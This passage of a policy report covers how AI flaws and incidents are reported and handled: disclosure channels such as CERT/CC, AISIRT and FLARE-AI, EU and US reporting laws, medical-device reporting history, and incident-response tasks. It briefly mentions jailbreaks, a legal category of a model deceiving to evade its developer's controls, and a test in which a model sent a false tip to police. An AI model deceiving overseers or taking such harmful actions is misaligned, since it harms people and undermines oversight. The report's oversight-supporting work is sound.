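Only CISA's form is meant to bring help during an emergency, and it is for organizations under attack, so it doesn't cover failures without an attacker. CERT/CC and the developers' vulnerability programs can get a flaw fixed, which protects other people later but does little for anyone already harmed. The public databases only record incidents. ATLAS is more like these databases than like CERT/CC, because MITRE collects its cases to learn how attackers target AI systems and how to defend against them.

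The twelfth system is the OECD's reporting framework, which has no form open to the public. Some governments, including the Dutch, use it to share information internally.

A public record still has some value, since another victim may find it and realize that she is not at fault. Independent researchers maintain AIAAIC, a catalog of incidents and controversies, largely to make such failures visible. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, accepts cases involving security, ethics or performance. But *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that neither AVID nor the AI Incident Database has a procedure for coordinating disclosure with the developer or letting the developer reply.

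Reports sent through a developer's own form reach the company that can change the model, but each form accepts only certain complaints. OpenAI has one form for ordinary users who see objectionable content and another, hosted by the company Bugcrowd, for security researchers. Google's vulnerability program accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Anthropic launched a separate, invitation-only bounty in 2024 for failures of its models' safeguards. Bounties often exclude bad content and misuse. Longpre and colleagues cite a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies that found many companies had no clearly defined reporting channel.

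Experts with good connections also get mixed results, though they have much more influence than a shop that rents a chatbot. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several large developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he says that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act.

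### Carnegie Mellon's AI response team

The AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which also houses CERT/CC, sounds closest to what a small deployer needs. It started in August 2023 and was fully operational by October. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team* describes the team's purpose as analyzing and responding to threats and security incidents that arise from AI, and leading research on how to do so.

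The same announcement said the team would address all sorts of AI systems, "most importantly" those in critical infrastructure, including defense and national security. About six months later, two of the team's leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, described its work at a security conference. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that the team concentrated on AI systems that defense and national security organizations use or are interested in. The Software Engineering Institute's podcast *Best Practices and Lessons Learned in Standing Up an AISIRT* also gives the team's aim as protecting national assets. Anyone may report a vulnerability to the team through CERT/CC's form, but the team was not set up to serve clinics and shops.

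Besides responding to incidents, the team develops tools for finding vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them and a service that tracks current threats. System administrators, network engineers, machine learning specialists and threat researchers can work together on a case. The team lead has to be able to explain the technical findings to the people affected. A small deployer would need that explanation more than a defense agency does.

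McIlvenny and Touhill said that vulnerabilities occur throughout an AI system, not only in the model. They found that the systems' complexity makes triage and diagnosis harder, and that good tools for finding the vulnerabilities did not yet exist. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report how many cases the team handled, so these lessons rest on the judgment of two experienced people and don't measure how well the new service works.

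### Five problems with the forms

Besides comparing forms, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academic researchers and nine worked for AI developers. Others came from incident databases, CERT/CC, CISA, bug bounty companies, child safety groups and policy bodies. The study identifies five recurring problems.

People have trouble finding the reporting channels and learning what happens to a report. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Only three of the twelve systems (Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's) let the reporter stay anonymous. Anonymity could matter to a nurse who doubts that her employer wants the failure known.

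Some reporting systems accept only vulnerabilities, while others accept any incident or hazard. They may also classify harm differently, so two databases can hold the same event under categories that are hard to match.

The number of fields varies even more, from 7 on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on the ATLAS form. A long form gives the recipient more information, but fewer people will finish it, and it can still omit important questions. Recipients said they need to know whether a flaw is already public before they can set priorities, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this.

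Eight of the systems have some process for coordinating with other organizations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to warn several companies usually has to fill in a separate form for each.

The last problem concerns child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. Someone who discovers that an image generator produces it may commit a crime by keeping or sending the evidence. According to the comparison, only the AI Incident Database offers guidance for such cases.

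### One form for many recipients

To address these problems, Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a free, open-source form for reporting flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents of every kind. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form stops the ordinary report and displays directions to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the form uses the other two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard.

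The reporter next identifies the AI system and may leave contact details. Further questions depend on the earlier answers, so a person who has ruled out malicious use doesn't have to describe an attacker's methods. The form has up to 30 fields, six of which are required. They cover who was harmed and how, how serious the problem is for one person and for society, and how to reproduce it. Once the reporter names a product, the form links to the policies the product may have broken.

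At the end, FLARE-AI produces a file in a standard format (JSON, or a version of it with links between the entries) that other organizations' systems can read. The reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone, and FLARE-AI does not store reports by default. She can also choose recipients from a list of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases, and the software sends them the file by email or through a direct connection. If she has tagged a particular model, the software adds the relevant developers to the list.

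Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, from July 2026, describes how one of these destinations, CERT/CC, handles reports. A report enters VINCE, CERT/CC's online system for coordinating vulnerabilities. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review it and, "if warranted," arrange disclosure with the developers and other companies affected. They can also issue a CVE number and publish a notice. The university writes that the AI community had no formal pathway for this until now. That is an overstatement, because AISIRT had invited reports through CERT/CC's form since 2023. The advance is that one report can now go to many recipients.

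It is unknown whether the form works for ordinary people. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as pop-up definitions and the option to answer "unknown." No shopkeepers or patients took part. Some of the academics asked whether the form was meant for everyday users or experts, and its designers decided it should serve both. But the sample report in the paper describes someone extracting part of a model's internal weights through OpenAI's programming interface, which an office manager is unlikely to try.

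Longpre and colleagues leave FLARE-AI's effect on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. Nobody has yet shown that a flaw reported through FLARE-AI gets fixed sooner. A fair test would follow similar reports sent through FLARE-AI and through the older forms, and compare how many led to a verified correction and how long each correction took.

### When is a wrong answer a flaw?

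Even when a report reaches the right person, it may not show whether anything needs fixing. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, an analyst can usually run the attack and see whether it works. Cattell and colleagues argue that machine learning is different because everyone expects a model to make some mistakes. A spam filter's supplier learns almost nothing from one junk email that gets through, but a simple method for getting any email through is worth reporting. Some errors are unacceptable even once, while others matter only as a pattern across many cases.

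Suppose, for example, that the clinic's booking assistant randomly gives wrong fasting advice once in every 200 times a patient asks. The product developer receives the complaint and asks the assistant the same question 20 times. The chance of getting 20 correct answers is 0.995 to the power of 20, or about 90%, so the developer will probably see nothing wrong and close the case. To have a 95% chance of catching the error, it would have to ask about 600 times. Meanwhile, if 1,000 patients a week ask the question across all the clinics, about five a week will get the wrong answer.

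*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposes judging such reports against the model card, a document in which the developer describes a system's purpose and limits. A flaw is unexpected behavior that falls outside the stated intent and scope. The breakfast advice is a flaw if the developer promised in the card that the assistant gives correct instructions for preparing for appointments. But if the card describes the product only as a booking tool, the developer could reject the report, even though patients will obviously ask it about food. Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once it is widespread enough, even if the developer did not plan for it.

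They also expect disputes. The user submits examples of the model's output, and the developer checks whether they support the complaint and whether the behavior violates the card. A developer can reject the report because the examples are unrepresentative, and may have supporting data that it doesn't want to publish. The user can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine that data in confidence. Without a panel, a user whose report is rejected can only argue the case in public. Bug bounty companies already run similar appeals, but a panel for AI reports would also have to rule on contested matters such as political bias.

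Cattell admitted on AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, a page for a public testing event, that the reporting process was mostly untested. The event, held at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, tried parts of it. Participants received model cards and submitted reports with statistical evidence, and a panel settled disagreements. The procedure therefore looks feasible, at least when the reporters are enthusiasts and the developer has agreed to take part, but a patient with one screenshot would not have the statistical evidence.

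*Securing AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that disclosures include working attacks more often, because published attacks on machine learning often ignore practical obstacles such as gaining access to the system or changes in lighting. Working attacks would help a developer distinguish real threats from attacks that work only in the laboratory. They cannot help with the fasting advice, where the best evidence is the product developer's record of the conversations.

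### Shared models and disappearing faults

A flaw in one AI product may exist in many others, because they use the same model or because different models fail in the same way. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) summarizes a plan that Longpre and others published in 2025 for sharing reports of such flaws. A disclosure center would tag each report, and organizations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3," one of its models, and a government agency could subscribe to reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity. The plan also includes standard report templates and legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. FLARE-AI puts part of the plan into practice.

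Repairing an AI system also differs from repairing ordinary software. The developer may retrain the model, change its design, put a filter in front of it or redefine what the product is for. Customers often can't see which version they are using, and once the developer has changed it, nobody outside can reproduce the fault to check the repair. A filter may block the exact wording in the complaint but miss a paraphrase. Cattell and colleagues also warn that a fault fixed in one version can return in a later one, so they want developers to keep the reported examples and retest them periodically.

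Some AI flaws fit the existing system. In 2019 CERT/CC published a notice about Cylance's malware detector, which used machine learning and would pass malicious files altered in a certain way. The flaw still received no CVE number. Cattell and colleagues propose giving such cases their own identifier, a "Common Flaws and Exposures" number. *Building Trust* (2024) adopts the idea for safety hazards in general and proposes that a neutral body assign the numbers after the reporter and the model's provider have analyzed the problem.

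Experts disagree about how much of the existing security and reporting system can be kept for AI. McIlvenny and Touhill concluded from their first months that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities" and that mature security processes should evolve to handle them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) argues that applying existing methods, whether from cybersecurity or from other kinds of AI reporting, is "doomed to fail." The unsolved problems it lists include protecting trade secrets in models and data, getting the right party to take responsibility for a vulnerability, and knowing which details others need in order to learn from an incident. It proposes an independent third party.

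The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because AISIRT uses "vulnerability" for weaknesses in software, methods of fooling a model and attacks that combine the two. Its experience is good evidence that a security team can handle these problems, but not that it can handle failures with no attacker, which it is less likely to have seen.

Broad intake with early sorting, as in FLARE-AI, is a reasonable way to address much of this. The reporter need not decide whether she has found a vulnerability, a hazard or an incident, and a recipient that handles only one type can filter out the rest. Broad intake can also bring together complaints from different clinics. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood the system and suggested software to group them by meaning. Those near-identical reports are the evidence for a fault that appears only once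 in 200 answers.

However, sorting reports cannot settle whether a rare error is acceptable or make a company accept responsibility. It also moves work from the reporter to the recipient, who must have staff to do it. Without that staff, a broad form would collect more reports, but nobody would read them.

### One clinic's report

Suppose the clinic's office manager wants to report the fasting advice after the father falls ill. She has his appointment record and a screenshot from his daughter, but she doesn't know which model the assistant uses.

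Her best first step is to call the product developer's support line. If a support agent asks the AI the same question a few times, gets the right answer and closes the ticket, she has no panel to appeal to. She could try the model developer, if the product developer will tell her who that is. The model developer's security forms don't fit, since nobody attacked anything. She might be able to use a form for objectionable content, but the sentence "a light breakfast is fine" doesn't obviously break a content rule and would be correct for many other appointments.

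CISA's form is for security incidents, and CERT/CC's is for vulnerabilities. AISIRT receives its reports through CERT/CC. The AI Incident Database could record the case, but its editors work mostly from news articles, and no newspaper has covered it. Even then, an entry would not reach the patients due at other clinics tomorrow.

FLARE-AI would accept the report, if she has heard of it. She answers that harm has occurred, that she sees no malicious use and that no abuse material is involved, so the report counts as a real-world incident. She does not know which model is involved and chooses "unknown," which presumably means the software cannot add the model's developer to the recipients. The product developer may be too small to be on the list, in which case she would have to download the file and email it to the support line she has already called. She removes the father's name from the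 screenshot and also sends the report to CERT/CC and an incident database.

CERT/CC's staff may decide that a wrong answer with no security consequence does not warrant coordination, and the database's editors may publish an entry. The product developer may or may not test the assistant 600 times. No one who receives the report is responsible for checking that the developer runs these tests, or for telling the other 299 clinics to phone their patients.

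## What does the law require small deployers to report?

As of December 2026, the AI laws of the European Union, California, New York and Colorado don't require the clinic to report the booking assistant's fasting advice. They also don't make anyone responsible in this case for testing the assistant and warning the other 299 clinics. These laws put most reporting duties on developers. Any duties they give deployers depend more on what the AI system is used for than on the size of the organization.

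### Europe's chain of reports

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of regulated products, as well as systems used in listed fields such as hiring, credit and public benefits. Suppose a town office uses a high-risk system to assess applications for housing support, and a clerk notices that it keeps rejecting families from two neighborhoods.

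The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the rules for deployers. When a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the developer (called the "provider" in the AI Act), and then the importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. If it has reason to think that normal use of the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The article makes no exception for small organizations.

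The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the developer to report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it establishes that the system caused the harm, or probably did, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement," which harms people in several member states. The developer may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and correct the fault, and inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the evidence. A similar rule would help the clinic, whose product developer could otherwise replace the faulty version before anyone saved a copy.

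If the town office cannot reach the developer, Article 26 applies Article 73 to the office itself, with any necessary changes. A town whose supplier has gone bankrupt could have to report the incident within 15 days, and perhaps also investigate it, even though the town has neither the model nor anyone who understands it.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what counts as serious. Harm to health includes any condition that puts a person in hospital, and the harm can be indirect, as when a wrong analysis of a scan leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. Violations of fundamental rights count only if the interference is significant and on a large scale. The clerk would find this hard to judge, because she may have seen six rejections, and only the developer or an authority could find out whether the same thing is happening in fifty other towns.

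The father's pneumonia would be serious enough to report if he was admitted to hospital, but the reporting rules do not cover the booking assistant. Ordinary appointment booking is not one of the listed fields, and an amendment this July clarified that user assistance, automation and convenience are not safety functions. The product developer would therefore have no duty to report under Article 73, and the clinic would have none under Article 26.

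### The postponement

That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed fields and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The delay covers Article 26 but not Article 73, which is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, Article 73 has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify them do not apply yet, so developers probably have nothing to report under it until late 2027.

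The delay was partly because member states had been slow to set up their national authorities, so some of the offices meant to receive the reports were not ready. The Commission also missed the act's August 2, 2025 deadline for issuing the guidance and published only a draft that September. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers events up to at least May 22, 2026, notes that the final version had not appeared.

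The act will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If the town office already uses its housing system and the developer doesn't change the design significantly, the clerk may have no duty to report for more than three years.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay," as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a developer's lawyers less reluctant to file one.

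### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers "frontier developers," companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which very few can afford. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

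The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- death or injury resulting from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

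Members of the public can report such incidents to the same office, which must review developers' reports but "may" review the public's. The daughter could report the breakfast advice, but the office could leave her report unread, and the event fits none of the four descriptions. The false tip to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't qualify either, because it injured nobody and did not help the model evade Anthropic's controls.

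Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require large frontier developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Neither state's law requires a clinic, shop or charity that only uses a model to report incidents.

### Colorado's repeal

Colorado came closest to requiring small deployers to report to a state authority. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the state's 2024 AI act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to notify the attorney general when they found it. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees that did not train the system on their own data would have been exempt from risk management programs and impact assessments, but they would still have had to notify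 the attorney general.

Colorado's original AI Act never took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, about six weeks before the old act was due to start. The new law applies from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

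The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires deployers to inform the people about whom they make important decisions, but not to report incidents to the state. It has no exemption based on size. A shop with six employees that uses software to rank job applicants will have to tell them in advance. Within 30 days of rejecting someone based on that ranking, it must explain the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can then ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for a person to reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable.

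These details could improve fault reports, since Longpre and colleagues found that the version is one of the things developers need to know. A rejected applicant in Colorado should be able to find out which version of the product the shop used, while the clinic's office manager cannot easily find this out for her booking assistant.

The Colorado law also requires developers to tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time. Such a notice might have prompted the 300 clinics to check their assistant after its overnight change, but they would not be entitled to one. The law excludes routine scheduling and, except for decisions about employment, exempts most health care providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and the companies that serve them. The exemption also saves the clinics some paperwork.

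### What the reporter gets back

| Law | Who must report or give notice | To whom, and how fast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office, without undue delay | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | National authority or AI Office, within 15, 10 or 2 days | Little effect until December 2027 |
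| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Developer, then importer or distributor and authority, immediately | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The state, within 72 hours | Starts January 1, 2027 |
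| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers, after an adverse decision | The person affected, within 30 days | Starts January 1, 2027 |

The laws require the developers of the largest models to report rare and extreme events, and they place duties on deployers mainly in fields where decisions about people are already regulated. An ordinary chatbot at a small business falls between the two. (The Cyber Resilience Act's duties, which concern the security of products, fall on manufacturers.)

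Small organizations that are exempt from reporting don't have to meet the deadlines, but the exemption doesn't get them help or information. In California, the developers' reports are exempt from public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. A clinic that uses an affected model could learn too little from the summary to know it should act.

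Organizations that do have to report are not promised much help either. Article 73 requires the European authority to take "appropriate measures" within seven days, which can include ordering a dangerous product off the market. It does not require the authority to reply to the clerk or help her decide what to tell the rejected families. By contrast, if a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a company, the July amendment requires the AI Office to say within four months whether it will. The most useful provision for a small deployer may be Article 20, which is also postponed. It will require a developer that corrects a high-risk system to inform deployers where applicable.

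Colorado gave its attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That person will enforce rules about notices and won't be available to help a shop find out why its software rejects the wrong people.

### Thirty-five years of reports on medical devices

US hospitals and nursing homes have been legally required to report harm from medical devices since 1991. Congress added the requirement after voluntary reporting failed. GAO found in 1986 that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

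A hospital or nursing home must now report within ten working days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It reports deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. The manufacturer then has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent serious harm to others. As in the EU's scheme, the organization using the product tells the supplier, and the supplier does most of the reporting to the government.

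Doctors' offices are exempt, and the two-doctor clinic probably counts as one. In 2016 Congress also excluded software for managing appointment schedules from the definition of a medical device, so the booking assistant is probably not a device under the law.

The FDA now receives more than two million medical device reports a year, most of them from manufacturers. Together, these reports can reveal problems that individual users might miss. A surgeon whose stapler misfires once may blame bad luck or poor technique, but between 2011 and early 2018 the FDA received more than 41,000 reports about surgical staplers, including 366 deaths. It used the reports to warn surgeons and later imposed stricter requirements on staplers used inside the body.

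Surgeons could not see most of those reports at the time because the FDA had let some manufacturers file summaries outside its public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the public database held 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunctions had gone into a hidden database. The FDA ended the program and released the records. A surgeon who checked the public database in 2016 would have found little cause for concern, and a small deployer could get the same false impression because California's reports are confidential.

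Hospitals have been much less reliable than manufacturers at reporting. Power morcellators, which cut up tissue so that a surgeon can remove it through a small incision, can spread an undetected cancer. They had been on the US market for more than twenty years before the FDA received its first report of this, in December 2013. Two years later, the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals that news reports had linked to morcellator cases or to infections from contaminated endoscopes. Some had failed to report deaths or serious injuries as the law required, and some lacked adequate reporting procedures. The FDA said it did not think these hospitals were unusual.

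In 2009 the health department's inspector general found that medical device reports to the FDA had doubled in four years, that FDA staff often did not read them promptly, and that the agency rarely acted when reports arrived late. The FDA warns that its database cannot show how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how often people use each device. Public counts of AI incidents have the same weakness, which mandatory reporting has not fixed for devices.

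### Would compulsion work for AI?

The argument for compulsory reporting follows from the earlier example, in which each of ten organizations gains by keeping quiet while the others report. A legal duty counters that incentive by penalizing silence. The duty matters most for developers with the worst failures, because they have the strongest reasons not to report them voluntarily. A law can also force a developer to investigate and preserve evidence, which no incident database can do.

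The device record supports this argument for manufacturers. They have staff to handle reports, and the FDA can inspect them and threaten their sales. They probably would not volunteer two million reports a year about their own products. AI developers are in a similar position, and they also hold the logs.

The objection is that a reporting duty without help burdens the organizations least able to comply and produces reports nobody reads. Hospitals' experience supports much of the first claim. They employ lawyers and safety officers, yet some still lacked a working procedure 25 years after the duty began. An office manager would probably do worse. The threat of a fine would not help her recognize that an AI system had caused a patient's pneumonia, and it might discourage her from looking.

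The second part of the objection is also true of devices, but manufacturers file most of those reports, so exempting every small facility would hardly reduce the total. The remedy is to pay enough people to read the reports. Colorado's 0.4 of a full-time employee would not be enough, even if the state were collecting them.

To give hospitals more support, the FDA started MedSun in 2002. It trains staff at the network's hospitals to recognize and report device problems, and shares what it learns with them. This is a sensible response to underreporting, but MedSun can't show how much training alone would achieve, because its hospitals volunteer and are probably more careful than most.

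On this evidence, the full duty to investigate and report should fall on AI developers, including those that sell ordinary products such as the booking assistant. The law could reasonably require a small deployer only to tell the developer promptly when someone has been seriously hurt. The deployer should also be able to send a copy of its report to someone outside the developer's company. Otherwise, the developer could close the complaint after 20 correct answers and no one else would know about it.

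## What would a response service for AI incidents have to do?

A copy of the clinic's report is useful only if the recipient can act on it. Computer response teams have a well-practiced set of tasks, and nearly all of them apply to AI. The teams take in reports, sort them, advise on containment (stopping the harm from spreading), save evidence, reproduce the fault, reach the developer, warn other customers, help to restore service and learn from the event. Some of these tasks are much harder with AI, and the people who need them done often lack the access to do them.

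### Why AI failures are harder to handle

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the booking assistant can give the right fasting advice at nine o'clock and the wrong advice at ten. The developer often holds the records that might explain the difference, and can also replace the model without notice. There may be no patch, because the mistake does not come from a line of code that a programmer could correct. A person can also be harmed while every system runs normally. The assistant was online and answered promptly when the daughter asked about breakfast, and nobody had broken into it.

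Some of these problems already exist with cloud software. A clinic that rents its appointment calendar can't read the supplier's logs, refuse an update or fix a bug, and responders have worked around those limits for years. Ordinary software has also hurt people while it seemed to be working. The UK Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls that its Horizon accounting system had wrongly reported. The randomness of AI answers and the lack of a patch are newer problems, although software has always had some intermittent bugs.

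The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) adds that AI "autonomously updates and evolves during operation." Some systems do, but a rented chatbot more often changes because its developer updated it or someone edited the documents it uses. The difference matters to a responder because whoever made a change can usually undo it.

NIST's (2026) program for its May workshop includes a talk by Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. He argues that the usual response cycle still applies but that agents create a specific weakness in each phase. People who give advice on AI incidents tend to treat AI as ordinary IT or to demand a completely new method, and he thinks both camps are wrong.

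### Taking and sorting reports

A computer response team usually gets its reports from whoever runs the affected system. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), uses such reports to help the organizations that send them, identify trends and write new advice. Information that organizations volunteer to the agency may not be used for regulatory purposes, which removes one reason not to report an incident.

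An AI incident service would also have to take calls from people who don't run any system, such as the daughter, and many callers won't know that AI played a part. The AI Safety Institute expects that responders will treat many AI incidents as ordinary security incidents at first, and discover that AI was involved only when they look for the cause. The person answering the phone doesn't need access to the system, but has to find out the product's name, when the incident happened, the exact words if the caller has them, and whether anyone else is in danger now.

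The answers also have to be comparable, so that analysts can connect one report with another. CISA changed its cyber incident form in November 2026 to cut duplicate questions, help analysts set priorities and spot attacks that might be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). An AI service needs comparable answers even more, because a single complaint about a rare wrong answer looks like bad luck.

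Security teams sort reports by what an attacker reached, such as machines, accounts or data. The most detailed guide for AI is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS. The framework's triage procedure begins by confirming that the event is a security incident, which would exclude the fasting advice. Its opening summary includes "patient/customer impact" among the criteria, which is a better test for a service that accepts reports of all kinds of failure.

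Judging that impact takes knowledge of the field. A nurse knows that eating breakfast before sedation can kill a patient, but a security analyst may not. The service would therefore need a list of doctors, benefits lawyers and other specialists to call, much like the list of outside experts CERT had in 1989. It would also need to ask the clinic which patients are due tomorrow and the product developer how many people asked the assistant about food, because no one else has that information.

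### Stopping the harm without losing the evidence

To contain a computer break-in, a team disconnects a machine, blocks an address or cancels a stolen password. For AI incidents, the Coalition for Secure AI lists further options, which are restoring an earlier model, tightening the filters, having a person approve answers, disabling an agent's tools and quarantining a document source the model consults. Most of these steps require a developer. The clinic can switch the assistant off, which is the right choice for an office that can use the telephone instead.

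In other places, switching off an AI system can do harm. Robert Saul manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps cloud customers with security incidents. His *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026) describes customers who improvised and did more damage than the attacker, because stopping an agent corrupted the work that depended on it or because going back to an earlier model broke other services. He gives no figures, and his customers run more complicated systems than a clinic does. But if a clinic stopped an assistant halfway through moving 40 appointments, some patients could be left without one.

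Uncertainty about the cause makes the choice harder. The AI Safety Institute sorts organizations by whether they can observe what an AI system is doing and whether they can control it. Those that can control a system but not observe it tend to overreact, since they can't tell which part to stop. Nearly every small deployer is in that position. Finding the cause can take weeks, so Brennen recommends writing a short-term containment plan for the meantime, before anyone uses the system. The clinic's plan could be one line long: turn off the assistant and take bookings by phone.

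Closing the chat window may not contain a system that can take actions. Lambros argues that responders have to contain an agent by limiting its permissions, because isolating part of the network may not stop it. The booking assistant holds a digital key to the clinic's calendar, and the thieves in the Drift case used keys of that kind. Saul advises customers to list every key and account that an AI system creates and to make a named person responsible for each. An office manager could do this for one product in a few minutes if the developer discloses which keys exist.

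Containment can also destroy evidence. New Zealand's GCSB (2025), which writes the government's information security manual, warns that powering off a computer can wipe information an investigator needs. Similarly, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests resetting the memory and purging the history of a model that remembers past conversations. This could erase the only record of what went wrong, so the coalition tells responders in its framework to make copies first.

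Those copies have to include more than a security log usually does. An investigator needs the answer exactly as the model gave it, because asking again will generally not produce the same one. The investigator also needs the standing instructions, the user's words, the settings, the model version, and any documents the model retrieved or tools it used, little of which appears in a user's screenshot.

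Saul points out that records must be collected before an incident to be available afterward, and he wants companies to keep them for at least as long as they typically take to notice a problem. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and it would have found nothing if it had deleted its test records after 30 days. Keeping records longer increases the risk to privacy, though, because patients' conversations contain details of their health. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends putting privacy controls on such logs and deciding at the design stage how long to keep them.

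An outside service cannot seize a developer's records, but it can promptly ask the developer to preserve the conversations from specific hours and the version of the chatbot in use at the time. A support desk is more likely to act on a precise request like this than on a complaint that the chatbot said something odd.

### Reproducing the fault and reaching the developer

A security analyst usually reproduces a fault by installing the same version of the program and repeating the attack. With an AI system, the affected version may no longer be available, and one trial proves little. Brennen wants every organization's policy to include a standard procedure for reproducing and verifying incidents.

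Checking a repair can take even more trials than finding the fault. Suppose the product developer rewrites the assistant's instructions and then gets 600 correct answers in a row. The developer can be 95% confident only that the error rate is now below about 1 in 200, which was the rate before the rewrite. The number of consecutive correct answers needed is roughly three divided by the error rate to be ruled out, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

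A program can send 30,000 questions overnight, but only the product developer can run it on the exact combination of model, instructions and documents that the clinics use. A response service could send questions through a clinic's public website, but it could test only the current version that way. The service would be more useful for advising how many trials are enough and examining the results.

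Replacing the generated answer with a fixed text is often better. The product developer could have the assistant display text approved by a doctor whenever anyone asks about food before a procedure. The developer would still need to test whether the assistant recognizes the question, but the advice could no longer vary.

All this depends on reaching the right company. A coordinator such as CERT/CC keeps contacts at many suppliers, while the clinic knows only the firm that sold it the assistant. The Coalition for Secure AI divides responsibility between "providers" and "consumers." Providers train models, build agents or host them, and should make the model robust and supply its basic safeguards. Consumers manage the instructions, filter the output, monitor compliance and detect incidents. But the framework's consumers include both application developers and the organizations that use their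 products. The product developer and the clinic therefore have the same duties, and it's unclear which of them should have noticed the breakfast advice.

A service would need named contacts at both the product developer and the model developer. It should send each report to both at once, because they may take weeks to agree on who is at fault.

### Warning, recovery and learning

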